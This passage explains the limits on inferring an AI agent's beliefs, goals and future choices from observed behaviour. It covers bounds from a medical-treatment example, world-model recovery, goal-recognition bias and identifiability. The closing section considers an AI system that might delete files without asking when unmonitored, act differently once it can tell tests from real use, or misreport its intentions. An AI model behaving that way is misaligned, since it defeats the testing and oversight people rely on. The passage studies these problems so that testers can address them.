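with every probability taken under d. The upper limit for d* changes in the same way. The larger denominator allows for not knowing how common that context will be after the intervention.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A hidden factor divides patients into five equally common types. Types 1 and 4 naturally have a particular blood pressure. A hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure.

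The table shows which patients do well in training and what two possible causal models predict once everyone takes the drug. The observer sees only the overall proportions, not any patient's type.

| Patient type | Has the level naturally | Does well in training | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | no | B only | neither | A only |
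| 3 | no | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | B only | A only |
| Share doing well | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly, but a system with model 1 would choose B for patients on the drug and a system with model 2 would choose A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change, and disagree about the other three.

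To see whether the observer can rule out A, take the worst case for B and the best case for A. At the natural level, B works for types 1 and 4, which is 40% of all patients, and A works for type 4, which is 20%. The other 60% of patients count as failures for B and successes for A:

- Smallest gap in favour of B: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.
- Smallest gap in favour of A: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the possibilities a little, because without any data both numbers would be −1. But the numbers are limits on the size of the gap, not probabilities, so they don't show that the system will probably choose B.

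In this simple setting, results could have ruled out a treatment only if more than half of the patients already had the right blood pressure. Suppose 90% did, and B worked for 80% of those patients and A for 50%. B would then succeed in at least 72% of all cases and A in at most 55%, so the observer could rule out A. Since there are only two treatments, the system would then be strongly predictable.

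The observer in this example uses the results of each treatment, never the system's choices, and assumes that the system has learned those results. If the system has not learned them, the limits no longer hold.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens to the medical example when the observer knows less. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| What the observer can assume | Smallest gap in favour of B | Smallest gap in favour of A |
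|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's probabilities may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the true outcome is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Instead of taking the drug, 90% of new patients have this blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
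| Something will change blood pressure in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem that past behaviour rules out nothing, whatever the data, if the observer knows which variables will change but not how. The fourth row shows that even basic statistics about the new patients can help, though the true limits in that case may be tighter than those the formula gives.

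Data from several environments can also tighten the limits. Suppose a new ward will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of ordinary patients already match on both. The observer has to assume the worst about the other 80%. If an earlier trial fixed diet, and 40% of its patients had the blood pressure the new ward will set, the observer has to assume the worst about only 60%. Knowing the causal structure also helps, for instance if a measured variable accounts for everything that influences both blood pressure and recovery.

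The method doesn't cover systems with feedback, such as a treatment that changes blood pressure, which in turn changes the next treatment. It also allows for every model that fits, however strange, so a forecaster with good reason to think some models are more likely than others can predict more.

### What the system thinks about fairness and harm

The same approach can test whether a system's behaviour shows that it regards its own decisions as unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define unfairness and harm by what would have happened otherwise, according to the system's model.

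A decision is fair to a patient if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another gender. The fairness gap is the expected utility in that imagined case minus the actual expected utility. If 70% of the patients in the first group do well, the gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has width 1 and includes zero, because nobody observes the same patient in both groups. So the observer can never show that the system considers a decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even close to fair.

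Harm is easier to limit. The perceived harm of one treatment compared with another is the probability, in the system's model, that a patient does badly with the first but would have done well with the second. It follows from this definition that

max(0, P(second works) − P(first works)) ≤ harm ≤ min(P(second works), 1 − P(first works)).

In the medical training data, the harm of B compared with A is therefore between 0 and 0.4. If B worked for 95% of patients, the harm could be at most 0.05. The paper prints a different inequality, which can't be right because it would give a harm of 1 for two treatments that always work.

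### What a world model reveals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like a more hopeful result. They study agents that accept goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n subgoals. Such an agent is competent if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The researchers prove that its policy then contains an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

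√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The theorem requires no assumption about how the agent works inside.

In the proof, the estimate comes from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time. An experimenter could ask a robot to try it ten times and let it choose between two targets, "at most r openings" and "more than r openings". A competent robot will choose "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7, so the experimenter can infer from the switch that the probability is around 0.7.

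Someone who only watches the robot may still be unable to tell what it believes, because the method requires an experimenter who can set many goals and see how the robot responds to each. A record of the robot pursuing its own goal doesn't include its responses to other goals. Richens and colleagues also point out that inverse planning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, while their method infers a world model from a policy and known goals. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the world model can't use either method.

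The estimate also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. When the agent performs badly, the cause may be a false belief or poor planning. The same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the observer assumes the agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs, but that is again an assumption about rationality. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, the researchers prove that nothing can be recovered.

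Even perfect transition probabilities leave out some causal information. If a patient's pulse and temperature change together, the same probabilities may fit whether the pulse affects the temperature or the temperature affects the pulse. An agent can reach its usual goals without knowing which is true, but it needs to know if a drug will hold the pulse at a set level. The medical example has the same problem, since its two models give the same predictions for what follows each treatment until someone intervenes on blood pressure.

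Later work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, though random behaviour makes the estimate less accurate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that are competent in only some situations, and test one transition at a time. In their maze, an agent fetched a key and opened a door in places that had passed the test, but often went in circles when sent for a pen and paper in places that had failed. Their test needs a reliable estimate of each transition's true probability, so it checks what an agent knows about things the tester already knows.

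Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent. An observer who looks for the beliefs that make an agent seem most sensible may therefore be wrong about the world.

### Goal recognisers and plans from one planner

Tests of goal recognisers can hide a similar problem. The standard data sets contain plans from a few planning programs and treat each plan as a separate problem. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (February 2026) groups five plans for each goal and counts the plans from which a recogniser identifies the right goal. In one block puzzle with half of the actions visible, the landmark method recognised the goal from only one of the five.

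The table shows the method's precision when a goal counts as recognised only if the method identifies it from at least a set number of the five plans.

| Actions seen | At least one plan | At least three plans | All five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The researchers conclude that the recogniser has a planner bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Requiring success on all five plans would lower the score of any recogniser that sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers also removed actions at random, so the five records differ in which actions are visible as well as in the route. On a more lenient measure, which also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals, the method scored 85% on the old data with 10% of the actions visible and 95% with half visible. On the new data, the scores were 82% and 97% when success on three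 of the five plans was enough, and fell to 76% and 91% only when all five were required.

The landmark method doesn't learn from recorded plans, so the study doesn't show how much planner bias affects the networks that do. Its results show that recognising a goal once, from a small part of one plan, is poor evidence that a recogniser will recognise it again when the agent takes a different route.

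### Which further observations help

Observing an agent in different circumstances often helps with these problems, while more records of the same kind don't help with any of them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, watching two optimal agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount rates determines the reward up to a constant. Watching the doctor for a week when the lift stopped mostly at the third floor would show which floor she prefers.

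If the observer already knows the agent's utility, similar experiments can reveal its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem that an agent's choices under many interventions reveal its causal model of the world. In the medical example, the most useful experiment is to give some patients the second drug and see how they respond to each treatment. A system that learned from the results would have to drop model 1, model 2 or both.

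Observing an agent in different environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the doctor who is perfectly mistaken acts like the ordinary one in all of them. To rule out the mistaken doctor, an observer must either assume that the doctor being observed is roughly rational or have evidence about how she plans, for instance from occasions when her goal is known.

### Forecasting an AI system outside its tests

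Suppose testers want to know whether an AI system will still ask permission before deleting files when nobody is monitoring it. Only 1% of their thousands of test runs were unmonitored, and those may differ from the rest in unknown ways. By the first theorem, the smallest gap in favour of asking can't be higher than 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. The testers therefore can't rule out that the system will delete files without asking, however reliably it asked in the monitored runs.

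Testers can predict much better what a system will do unmonitored if they choose at random which runs to leave unmonitored. Those runs then won't otherwise differ systematically from the rest, and with enough of them the testers can measure the unmonitored behaviour directly. This works only for conditions the testers can create. If the system can tell a test from real use, no number of test runs will show what it does in real use. The testers then have to assume that the difference doesn't matter, or look for evidence inside the system.

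People trying to predict a system's behaviour could also ask it what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because what a system says it will do may not match what it does.
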